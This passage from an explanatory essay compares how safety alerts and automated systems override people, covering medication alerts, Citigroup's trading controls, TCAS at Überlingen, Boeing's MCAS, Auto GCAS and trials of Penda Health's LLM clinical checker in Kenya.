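A system can reserve hard stops for the most dangerous orders, use soft stops for less dangerous ones, and show no alert for the rest. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025) recommends limiting interaction alerts to severe risks. An AI that checks clinicians' decisions in Kenyan clinics sorts its alerts into three colours. Citigroup's software also had two tiers, but showing both in one list and letting the trader dismiss hundreds of soft warnings with one click removed most of the benefit.

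Limits on absolute size are a simple way to catch gross errors if they apply to the right quantity. Citigroup's hard blocks applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. The orders in the mistaken basket averaged about $1.3 billion, so most of them passed. London had no hard limit on a basket's total value, although the bank's New York desk had introduced one in May 2013. By 2022 the New York limit was $4 billion, and the FCA found that the same control in London would have cancelled the entire basket. The firm added the control in London eleven days after the incident and reduced the limit for each stock to $250 million.

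Even the new limit is almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell. An order entered as $580 million instead of $58 million would face only soft warnings, so those still have to be readable. The software also needs a safe default for missing data. When it couldn't calculate the basket's value, it showed a warning that the trader could dismiss. Holding the order until somebody had worked out its size would have been safer, with little downside.

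Software can require a reason before it lets someone past a stop, but a reason such as "will monitor" fits almost any patient and takes no thought. The Philadelphia block accepted one specific diagnosis, which a colleague could check against the patient's record. This requirement is more demanding, but the exception helps only patients whose circumstances the designers foresaw.

Approval by a second person covers unforeseen cases. In London, one trader could release $196 billion of orders without it. Citigroup had already decided to require such approval elsewhere. After a 2018 error that cost it $2.7 million, it told the Prudential Regulation Authority that a senior trading desk head would have to approve any order without a price limit. The approver has to understand the request and be free to answer it, so the desk covering for absent colleagues on a bank holiday would have been a poor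 choice. The same requirements apply to users who see approval prompts from some software agents.

A hard stop needs an emergency route for orders that can't wait. One option is to let a doctor declare an emergency and proceed at once, with a pharmacist reviewing the decision immediately afterwards. If this cut harmful delays in the worked example from 10% of right orders to 1%, the hard stop would be the better choice even if a wrong order did only about a fifth as much harm as a delay. But if doctors started declaring emergencies routinely, the hard stop would in effect be a soft stop that takes more typing to override.

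### Learning from overrides

Logging who overrode which stop, and why, can reveal both problems. AMIA advises hospitals to set up a working group that tracks override rates and users' feedback, and decides which alerts to delete, edit or add.

Sometimes the log shows that the alert itself is faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to verify the list of medicines a patient was taking before admission. The reminder appeared when a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it, so the doctor could not usefully respond. Another alert, intended for staff admitting patients, also interrupted outpatient staff who opened the record.

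Other alerts work as designed but aren't worth the interruption. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, a hospital asked its doctors which of 35 alerts were the most troublesome. The worst was a notice that pharmacists would not check prescriptions after a certain time. The hospital removed two types of alert that it considered unimportant for safety, including one that only told the doctor that a drug was powerful.

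A hospital shouldn't delete an alert just because doctors override it often. An alert that is right once in 50 times may be worth keeping if that one case would have been fatal. Reviewers need to check what happened to a sample of the patients whose alerts doctors dismissed.

They also need to review the limits themselves. Citigroup's trading system suspended sales of a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. The firm raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not look at it again until after the incident. At 15%, the control suspended only eight of the mistaken orders. The firm restored the 5% threshold four days later.

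### Trials of fewer and better warnings

A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, published in 2024, tested whether it helps to show alerts only for drug combinations that are high-risk in intensive care. Experts had judged 62% of the potential interaction alerts clinically relevant, according to NEJM Journal Watch. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* reports that patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations with the filtered alerts. Only five of the units had used interaction alerts before, so part of the improvement may have come from introducing alerts in the other four rather than from removing irrelevant ones.

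More recent studies have tested alerts designed to prompt a different response. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* tested a pop-up for clinicians treating bacterial sinusitis. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%. Other sinusitis care, which the alert was not expected to affect, changed little, so a general improvement in treatment is a less likely explanation for the rise. Clinicians took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge the alert, which was evidently enough to change some prescriptions, but 70% of patients still did not get the best treatment.

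*Electronic Health Record Intervention and Deprescribing for Older Adults* (Lauffenburger, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 201 primary care physicians in Massachusetts. Their 1,146 patients were 65 or over and taking sedatives or other drugs that can be risky at that age. One group of physicians received a message at the patient's first visit to start discussing a reduction in the drugs, and a reminder at the second visit. Another group received a prompt at the first visit and a reminder in their inbox four weeks later. The rest received no prompts.

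| | Prompts at two visits | Prompt, then inbox reminder | No prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients whose physician stopped or reduced a drug | 36.8% | 34.3% | 26.8% |
| Patients who died | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.8% |

Both sets of prompts significantly increased the share of patients whose physicians stopped or reduced a drug, without blocking anything. The trial did not include conventional pop-ups, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the redesign. Roughly 6, 14 and 7 patients died, too few to establish whether either approach made patients safer.

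Much of the other research is less reliable. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 13 randomised trials and 56 before-and-after studies of prescribing alerts. Only two of the trials concealed which group the next participant would join, a standard precaution against bias. Only 12 of the before-and-after studies accounted for seasonal changes, which can matter a great deal for antibiotics.

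## Collision avoidance in aircraft: who prevails when pilot and machine disagree

A hard stop in prescribing or trading software blocks an action. Some aircraft systems go further and instruct the pilot or move the controls themselves. Two aircraft on a collision course may be less than a minute apart, so somebody has to decide in advance who prevails if the pilot and the machine disagree.

When people and automated systems disagree in flight, the outcome can differ from one system to another. TCAS gives airline pilots instructions that take precedence over an air traffic controller's. MCAS, on the Boeing 737 MAX, repeatedly pushed the nose down while pilots tried to raise it, and 346 people died in two crashes. Auto GCAS pulls a fighter jet away from the ground when its pilot fails to.

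### How TCAS keeps two aircraft apart

Controllers on the ground normally keep aircraft apart. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a backup for when controllers fail. It relies on transponders, the onboard radios that answer radar signals with the aircraft's altitude.

1. TCAS sends out signals that make nearby transponders reply, at ranges of up to about 14 nautical miles according to the FAA. From the replies it calculates each aircraft's distance and altitude.
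2. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left. Two aircraft eight nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots have 30 seconds.
3. Between 20 and 48 seconds before the closest approach, according to the *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022), a voice calls "traffic, traffic." This *traffic advisory* alerts the pilots to look for the other aircraft and get ready.
4. If the danger remains, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend." When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew goes up and the other down, as EUROCONTROL's *Overview of ACAS II* (2014) explains.
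5. TCAS reassesses the threat every second, and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the instruction.

TCAS does not account for controllers' clearances or pilots' intentions, and it can't detect an aircraft without a transponder. On most aircraft the pilots fly the avoidance manoeuvre themselves, though *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* notes that some Airbus autopilots can fly it for them.

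### Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots and a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft. For years, his employer had let one controller work alone on quiet nights while the other rested. He noticed the conflict too late to guarantee the required separation.

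BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders.

| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | | Controller begins an instruction to descend |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend"; the crew starts down two seconds later | TCAS: "climb"; the crew is starting to descend |
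| 29 | | Controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 13 | Crew tells the controller about its TCAS descent | |
| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb" |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction between TCAS and the controller. A copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was "guiding us down." The pilot flying then pulled back on the controls, which stopped the descent from steepening. One second later, the controller repeated his instruction, and the pilot pushed forward again. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

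The controller did not know what TCAS had instructed either crew to do, because the system had no link to him. His own instruction was a reasonable way to separate two aircraft at the same height. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would probably have passed safely beneath it. The aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. They collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

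The BFU blamed the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's decision to descend against the TCAS instruction. But it also found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, a TCAS guide for pilots described the system as a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller's instructions had priority.

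### The machine outranks the controller

The German investigators asked for a clear rule in favour of TCAS. So did Japan, after two airliners nearly collided there in 2001. MiGFlug reports that ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, changed its regulations in November 2003 to give a TCAS resolution advisory precedence over a controller's instruction.

Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it contradicts the controller, according to *Resolution advisories* (2025) by the Swiss regulator FOCA. Once a pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path (ICAO, 2022). A traffic advisory, unlike a resolution advisory, does not allow pilots to depart from the controller's instructions (EUROCONTROL, *ACAS II Bulletin*, 2016).

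TCAS is a better choice than the controller for the final seconds because it can coordinate both aircraft without a radio call and keeps working when a controller is busy or has made a mistake. At Überlingen, a rule that the controller always prevails might also have worked if both crews had followed it.

TCAS instructions do not always take priority, however. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* cites an exception for basic dangers such as hitting the ground. Aircraft software has a similar ranking, in which a ground warning suppresses TCAS instructions. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) covers a weakness this creates. Jamming or faking satellite navigation signals can cause false ground warnings, which then suppress a genuine instruction to avoid another aircraft.

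### How often pilots comply

The most detailed evidence comes from Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*. They examined 1,176 initial instructions that lasted at least eight seconds, drawn from a year of radar recordings covering more than nine million flight hours in the busiest European airspace. They scored the pilots' responses in two ways. The strict method checked only whether the aircraft had reached the required rate of climb or descent. The other gave the pilot five seconds to react and allowed for how quickly an aircraft can safely change its vertical speed.

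| Response after eight seconds | Strict method | Allowing time to react |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak, or no response | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

Most of the pilots whom the strict method counts as flying the wrong way, a third of the total, were probably just slow to finish a correct manoeuvre. About two-thirds of the instructions were to level off, and the aircraft were typically climbing or descending at more than 2,100 feet a minute. A competent pilot climbing at that rate who reacts in five seconds, then slows the climb as quickly as expected, is still climbing at about 650 feet a minute after eight seconds, so the strict method would count that pilot as disobeying.

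Even by the more generous method, many pilots responded poorly. Only about a third properly followed instructions to climb or descend. Across all instructions, airline crews responded properly 59% of the time and business jet crews 40%. TCAS strengthens or reverses its first instruction when the first manoeuvre is not working. More than half of the responses to these changes were wrong, though there were few such cases.

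Pilots report much better compliance than radar data show. In a survey by EUROCONTROL and the airline trade body IATA, 3,800 pilots from 95 countries said they had not followed 15% of instructions, most often because they could see the other aircraft. If that were the main reason, compliance should be worst at low altitude, where other aircraft are easier to see, but Michalski and Drozdowski found poor compliance at high altitude as well. Seeing the other aircraft is also a weak reason to disobey, because a pilot may be looking at the wrong one and cannot tell what the other crew is about to do.

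Pilots may also ignore instructions because doing so usually has no consequences. Many level-off instructions go to crews who were about to level off anyway, 1,000 feet from the other aircraft. This could teach pilots to discount the instructions, as clinicians do with drug alerts. The radar study did not cover pilots' reasons, so this is a guess.

Compliance matters most in close encounters. Among aircraft that passed within a nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of another aircraft, the two that properly followed a climb instruction had an average vertical separation of 625 feet. The 17 that did not respond averaged 297 feet, and one of them had only 24. The samples are small, but the difference is in the expected direction.

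Mid-air collisions have been rare since airliners began carrying TCAS, and Bloomberg reports that most of those since then happened when TCAS was not working or pilots did not follow it. One remedy for poor compliance is to have the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* promotes this option, though Airbus sells the feature and so has a commercial interest in it. Another remedy is to give airlines better data on their own crews. IATA planned to add the more generous measure to its data-sharing dashboard in 2025.

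### MCAS and the 737 MAX

TCAS leaves the flying to the pilot on most aircraft, but the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX moved a control surface itself. Boeing had given the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

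MCAS activated when a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave a high reading. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it in normal flight.

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. The sensor's high reading triggered MCAS, an automated flight control system, which pushed the nose down. The captain raised it again with the electric trim switches on his control column, but five seconds after he released them, MCAS pushed the nose down again because the reading was still high. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another faulty reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

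The pilots could stop MCAS with two cut-out switches between their seats, which disconnected the motor that moved the stabiliser. But they first had to realise that the stabiliser was the problem, while the faulty sensor that had triggered MCAS was also making the captain's control column shake and causing false warnings about speed and altitude. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Pulling back hard on the column, which stopped automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS.

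The Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight, the evening before the crash. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, used the cut-out switches and landed safely. The switches could therefore save an aircraft if the crew identified the problem in time. The Ethiopian crew also used them, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the pilots could not turn the hand wheel that moves the stabiliser when the motor is off. They appear from the flight data to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

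Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and respond to an unexpected nose-down movement. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions without simulating the sensor failure or the other alerts that came with it, so the tests left out much of what made the real emergency confusing.

The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020 with a redesigned MCAS:

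- The software compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree by too much.
- MCAS activates only once each time the nose rises too high.
- It can't move the stabiliser so far that the pilot is unable to overcome it by pulling back on the column.

Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree but not which one is right. Switching MCAS off is a sensible default because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without it. The comparison would not help if both sensors failed in the same way, just as double-checking by nurses does not catch an error that both nurses make. The other two changes limit the damage from such a failure.

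### A fighter that pulls itself up

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) also takes control from the pilot, but it has a much better record. It is meant to prevent crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Such crashes account for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

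Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who blacked out in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from more than three miles up to under 4,400 feet in seconds, while his instructor called "Two recover" over the radio. The student could not respond, but the jet rolled upright and climbed away.

The system continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 G, and then returns control. The pilot can override the system, according to Defence Blog.

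Its designers ranked its three requirements:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed its limits or put the pilot in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

The collision-avoidance system ranks preventing collisions last because fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose. A system that interrupted them would be dangerous in combat, and pilots would be tempted to switch it off. Under this ranking, the system will fail to prevent some crashes in order to avoid causing others.

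An automatic system that acts late is much less likely to override a pilot by mistake. Suppose a jet is diving at 45 degrees and 480 knots. It loses about 570 feet a second, and a 5-G pull-up takes roughly another 1,500 feet. An automatic system can wait until the jet is a little above 1,500 feet. A warning that gave the pilot three seconds to react would have to sound at about 3,200 feet, when a pilot on an attack run may have everything under control. By the time the automatic system acts, almost any pilot who was able to pull up would have done so. In the first rescue, the system pulled a pilot out of a steep attack dive "at the very last possible second," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

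*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, the latest official count. AFRL's July 2021 figures were 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. These saves are more convincing than the "lifesaving interventions" attributed to Martha's Rule, because an unconscious pilot seconds from the ground would almost certainly have died without the system. The count does not include crashes that the system failed to prevent or occasions when it interfered for no reason. In testing, it performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Shapiro.

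The U.S. Air Force is still upgrading the system and extending its use, as it reports in *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). The U.S. Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

### When a machine can have the last word

The three systems differ in ways that help explain their results.

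| | TCAS | Original MCAS | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Separate two aircraft vertically | Lower a nose that is too high | Pull away from the ground |
| Information used | Transponder replies | One angle sensor at a time | Satellite position, altitude and terrain map |
| When it acts | Seconds before a possible collision | Whenever the reading was high, repeatedly | At the last moment |
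| Who prevails | TCAS over the controller | MCAS, unless the crew disconnected it | The system, unless the pilot overrides it |
| Way out | The crew usually flies the manoeuvre and can refuse | Two switches, after a diagnosis | A pilot override |

All three have a narrow task, so engineers can test the situations that matter and pilots can learn what to expect. MCAS shows that a narrow task is not enough. It did one simple thing, but it acted on data from one faulty sensor, and pilots did not know it existed.

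The case for giving a machine final authority is strongest when there is no time to ask anyone. The escalation threshold derived earlier, *q* − *R*/*E*, falls as the harm from asking (*R*) approaches the harm from an error (*E*). If waiting for an answer means hitting the ground, asking does as much harm as the error, so the threshold is zero or lower and the machine should act. This argument does not apply to MCAS, because when its sensor failed in normal flight, nothing had to happen within seconds and the safest action was to do nothing.

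Überlingen is the best evidence for setting the order of precedence in advance. Both TCAS units worked and gave compatible instructions, but the crews had no clear common rule about whether to follow them. With MCAS, nobody seems to have decided that the machine should prevail over a pilot who was pulling the other way, but it did because it kept activating after the pilot had corrected it.

The two Lion Air flights show why an override has to be easy to use. The same aircraft had the same fault on both flights, but only one crew found the cutout switches. An override works best when it is something a pilot would do naturally, such as pulling back on the column, without first having to work out which system is at fault.

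Three systems are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially since MCAS failed to meet several at once. An easy override can also conflict with a firm rule of precedence. An F-16 pilot who overrides Auto GCAS mainly risks their own aircraft, while an airline pilot who overrides TCAS may fly into another aircraft whose crew is relying on both crews to obey it. The exceptions for airline pilots therefore have to be narrower.

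## An AI that checks clinicians' decisions in Kenyan clinics

TCAS and Auto GCAS each guard against a single danger. Clinicians can make many more kinds of mistakes, from missing a symptom to prescribing the wrong antibiotic, and nobody can write a rule for each. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses AI Consult as a general check on clinicians' decisions. The tool is built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and can challenge a decision but can't block it.

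Most of Penda's patients see a *clinical officer*, who has about three years of training and works without a doctor in the room. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case from one clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. An alert recommended checking his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

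### From a button to a background check

Penda had already tried software with fixed decision trees. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, helped by other work to improve quality. But the decision trees covered only some common conditions.

The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button in the patient's electronic record and chose a type of advice. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that its use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. Clinicians mostly used it for difficult or unclear cases and skipped it when a case looked familiar. Obong'o and colleagues warn that overconfident clinicians will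 underuse a tool that works only on request. A clinician who sees a baby with an apparent cold, for example, would probably not think to ask for advice.

The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs in the background. When a clinician fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

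- **Green** means no concern, and a tick appears.
- **Yellow** means a moderate concern, and a bell appears that the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red** means a serious concern, and a pop-up appears that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

Even a red alert is a soft stop, because the clinician can acknowledge it without changing the patient's care. Managers can see afterwards how often this happens, but the software does not escalate the case to anyone else during the visit.

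### When to interrupt

Penda first considered running the check when a clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. Running it earlier risked producing comments on unfinished notes. Penda decided to run it when the clinician leaves a field. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone for medicine, when an alert would have come too late, so Penda had to coach them to write during the visit.

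Testing also exposed a loop:

1. A red alert about an earlier stage appeared while the clinician was typing the clinical notes.
2. The clinician acknowledged the alert.
3. The software treated this click as a signal to check the notes, although they were unfinished.
4. The model found gaps in the half-written notes and returned another red alert.

Engineers broke the loop by stopping acknowledgements from triggering checks. Testing the model on completed records would have missed this fault because it lay in the timing of the alerts.

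Penda sets the threshold for each colour with written instructions and examples in the model's prompt. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Early versions also raised red alerts for missing details of the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on them all would have required too big a change in how clinicians worked, so Penda relaxed that threshold.

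The first design had no green tick, so clinicians could not tell whether the model had found nothing or had not finished, and they waited. Replies also slowed when many clinicians used the tool at once, until engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, since better advice would be of little use if it arrived after the clinician had decided.

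### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues studied the second version in 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians the tool. For the others, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the written records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

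After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits, and one fewer treatment error for every 14. Based on these figures, the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to about 49%.

The alerts achieved little at first. Korom and colleagues counted a visit as "left in red" if the model's last response on some part of it was still red. At the start, 35–40% of visits were left in red, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Penda then appointed enthusiastic clinicians to coach their colleagues, and told each clinician how their rate compared with others'. The rate fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at about 40% without it. The reduction in treatment errors was only 4% in the first month, which could have been chance. Coaching probably helped, but Penda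 also made the software faster and more reliable during that month, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer initial red alerts. The share of visits in which the model's first response to at least one part was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that clinicians learned to avoid mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned to write notes that the model would not flag. Their notes did get longer, and the doctors on the panel judged only from the notes. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rated the same kind of records, and its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that writing for an AI checker could explain the larger figure.

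The colours did carry information about errors. The table compares the model's final response with the doctors' ratings.

| Final response | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

A green tick was weak reassurance, since doctors found a treatment error in a third of the visits where the model had no concern about treatment. For the choice of tests, the colours did not distinguish good decisions from bad ones at all. The doctors' own judgements were also unreliable, as two doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained a treatment error.

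Patients did not report a clear benefit. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool's help did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it. This difference could easily be due to chance. Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients for this follow-up. Their answers may also be a poor guide to the quality of care, because patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere.

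Korom and colleagues judged two deaths potentially preventable if clinicians had seen and followed the alerts. One patient was a young adult with chest pain. The software generated several red alerts but did not show them, because the clinician was in the group without the tool. The other patient was an infant with low blood oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. The model recommended giving oxygen, but red alerts were not yet reliably visible, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

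The study had a clear conflict of interest. OpenAI funded it and took part in the analysis, and all but one of the 18 authors came from OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings reduce the risk of bias, but the results needed an outside test.

### When the advice is harmful

A check can also introduce errors. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues looked for such errors in the first version of AI Consult in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026). They had doctors review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had asked for the tool's most detailed advice.

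The doctors found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), most often about medicines. In 67 of these, the advice appeared in the clinician's final notes, fully in 25 cases and partly in 42. Fabrications or factual mistakes occurred in 3.4% of visits. In one, the model read "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the advice.

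A safety concern appeared in 547 of the clinicians' original notes, and the AI's advice helped reduce the risk in 118 of them. The paper's abstract describes all 118 risks as fully mitigated, but according to the detailed results, 67 were fully mitigated and 51 partly.

Clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful advice, while the tool improved only 22% of the risky notes. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on good advice, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. When they re-examined the 37 most serious cases, they found that in many of them the AI had endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who changed nothing could then count as having adopted harmful advice, whereas improving a risky note required the clinician to change something. Clinicians made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of all visits,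 so their tendency to leave notes unchanged could explain much of the gap. Endorsing a mistake can still do harm if it makes the clinician more confident. Experiments that plant errors in an AI's advice test more directly whether clinicians accept bad suggestions.

The balance of 118 improved notes against 67 harmful ones is favourable but uncertain, because the review had no comparison group and one doctor accounted for ten of the 37 most serious ratings. Clinicians also chose when to ask for advice, so the balance might differ for a tool that checks every visit.

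### A trial that followed patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether the second version improved patients' health (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to Michigan Public.

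The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family doctors classified the events without knowing which group the clinician was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

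Raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions when the two groups have different mixes of patients. An invented example with two clinics shows how.

| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

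The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because three-quarters of its patients come from the clinic where failure is more common. Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the distortion.

The real trial had similar imbalances because it randomised clinicians rather than patients. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics that, like Zimmerman, had more patients in the AI group, the raw totals would make the AI look worse than it was. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate of the AI's effect, but it does not establish that the AI helped.

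The estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. They are weaker evidence than separate estimates for each clinic would be, because the statistical model pulls each one towards the overall average.

Public accounts of the trial reported different numbers. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw figures of 2.2% and 2.0%. Someone who read only one of these accounts could misjudge which group did better.

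The trial confirmed that the tool improved notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan or completeness were about 70% higher with the AI. Few patients were hospitalized or died, 14 in the AI group and 17 in the other. Independent reviewers attributed none of these cases to the AI, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### Good alerts, poor responses

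The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly so in 42.4%, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. It was neutral about the rest.

Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases, whereas doctors who dismiss drug-interaction alerts often have a good reason. Clinicians ignored only 232 alerts, so in at least 484 of the unjustified responses they had followed some or all of the advice.

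The 92% figure doesn't measure how often the AI correctly identified a mistake (its positive predictive value), because advice to ask another question or repeat a measurement can be safe and appropriate even if the clinician's original decision was right. The panel had also read the AI's advice, which may have made any departure from it look like a mistake. Clinicians in the earlier study complained of red alerts that didn't take account of what they had written. One said the tool flagged injections even when the notes showed that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

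Penda could send unresolved red alerts to a more senior clinician, much as Kaiser's remote nurses screen alerts about deteriorating patients. But Penda handles over 1,000 visits a day. If clinicians left a red alert unresolved in 20% of them, the senior clinician would have to settle about 200 disputes a day, often while the patient waited. Penda would probably have to refer only the most dangerous cases.

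### Examining the patient as well as the notes

The Kenyan ratings depend on what clinicians wrote down. If a clinician misses a symptom or leaves it out, neither the AI nor a doctor reading the notes will know about it. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), Abaluck, Pless and colleagues avoided this problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, by having a doctor examine the same patients.

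The study included 660 patient visits and worked like this:

1. A community health worker, with less training than a doctor, saw the patient and wrote a care plan.
2. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker revised it. The model was OpenAI's o1-mini, according to the AEA RCT Registry.
3. A doctor at the clinic examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment.
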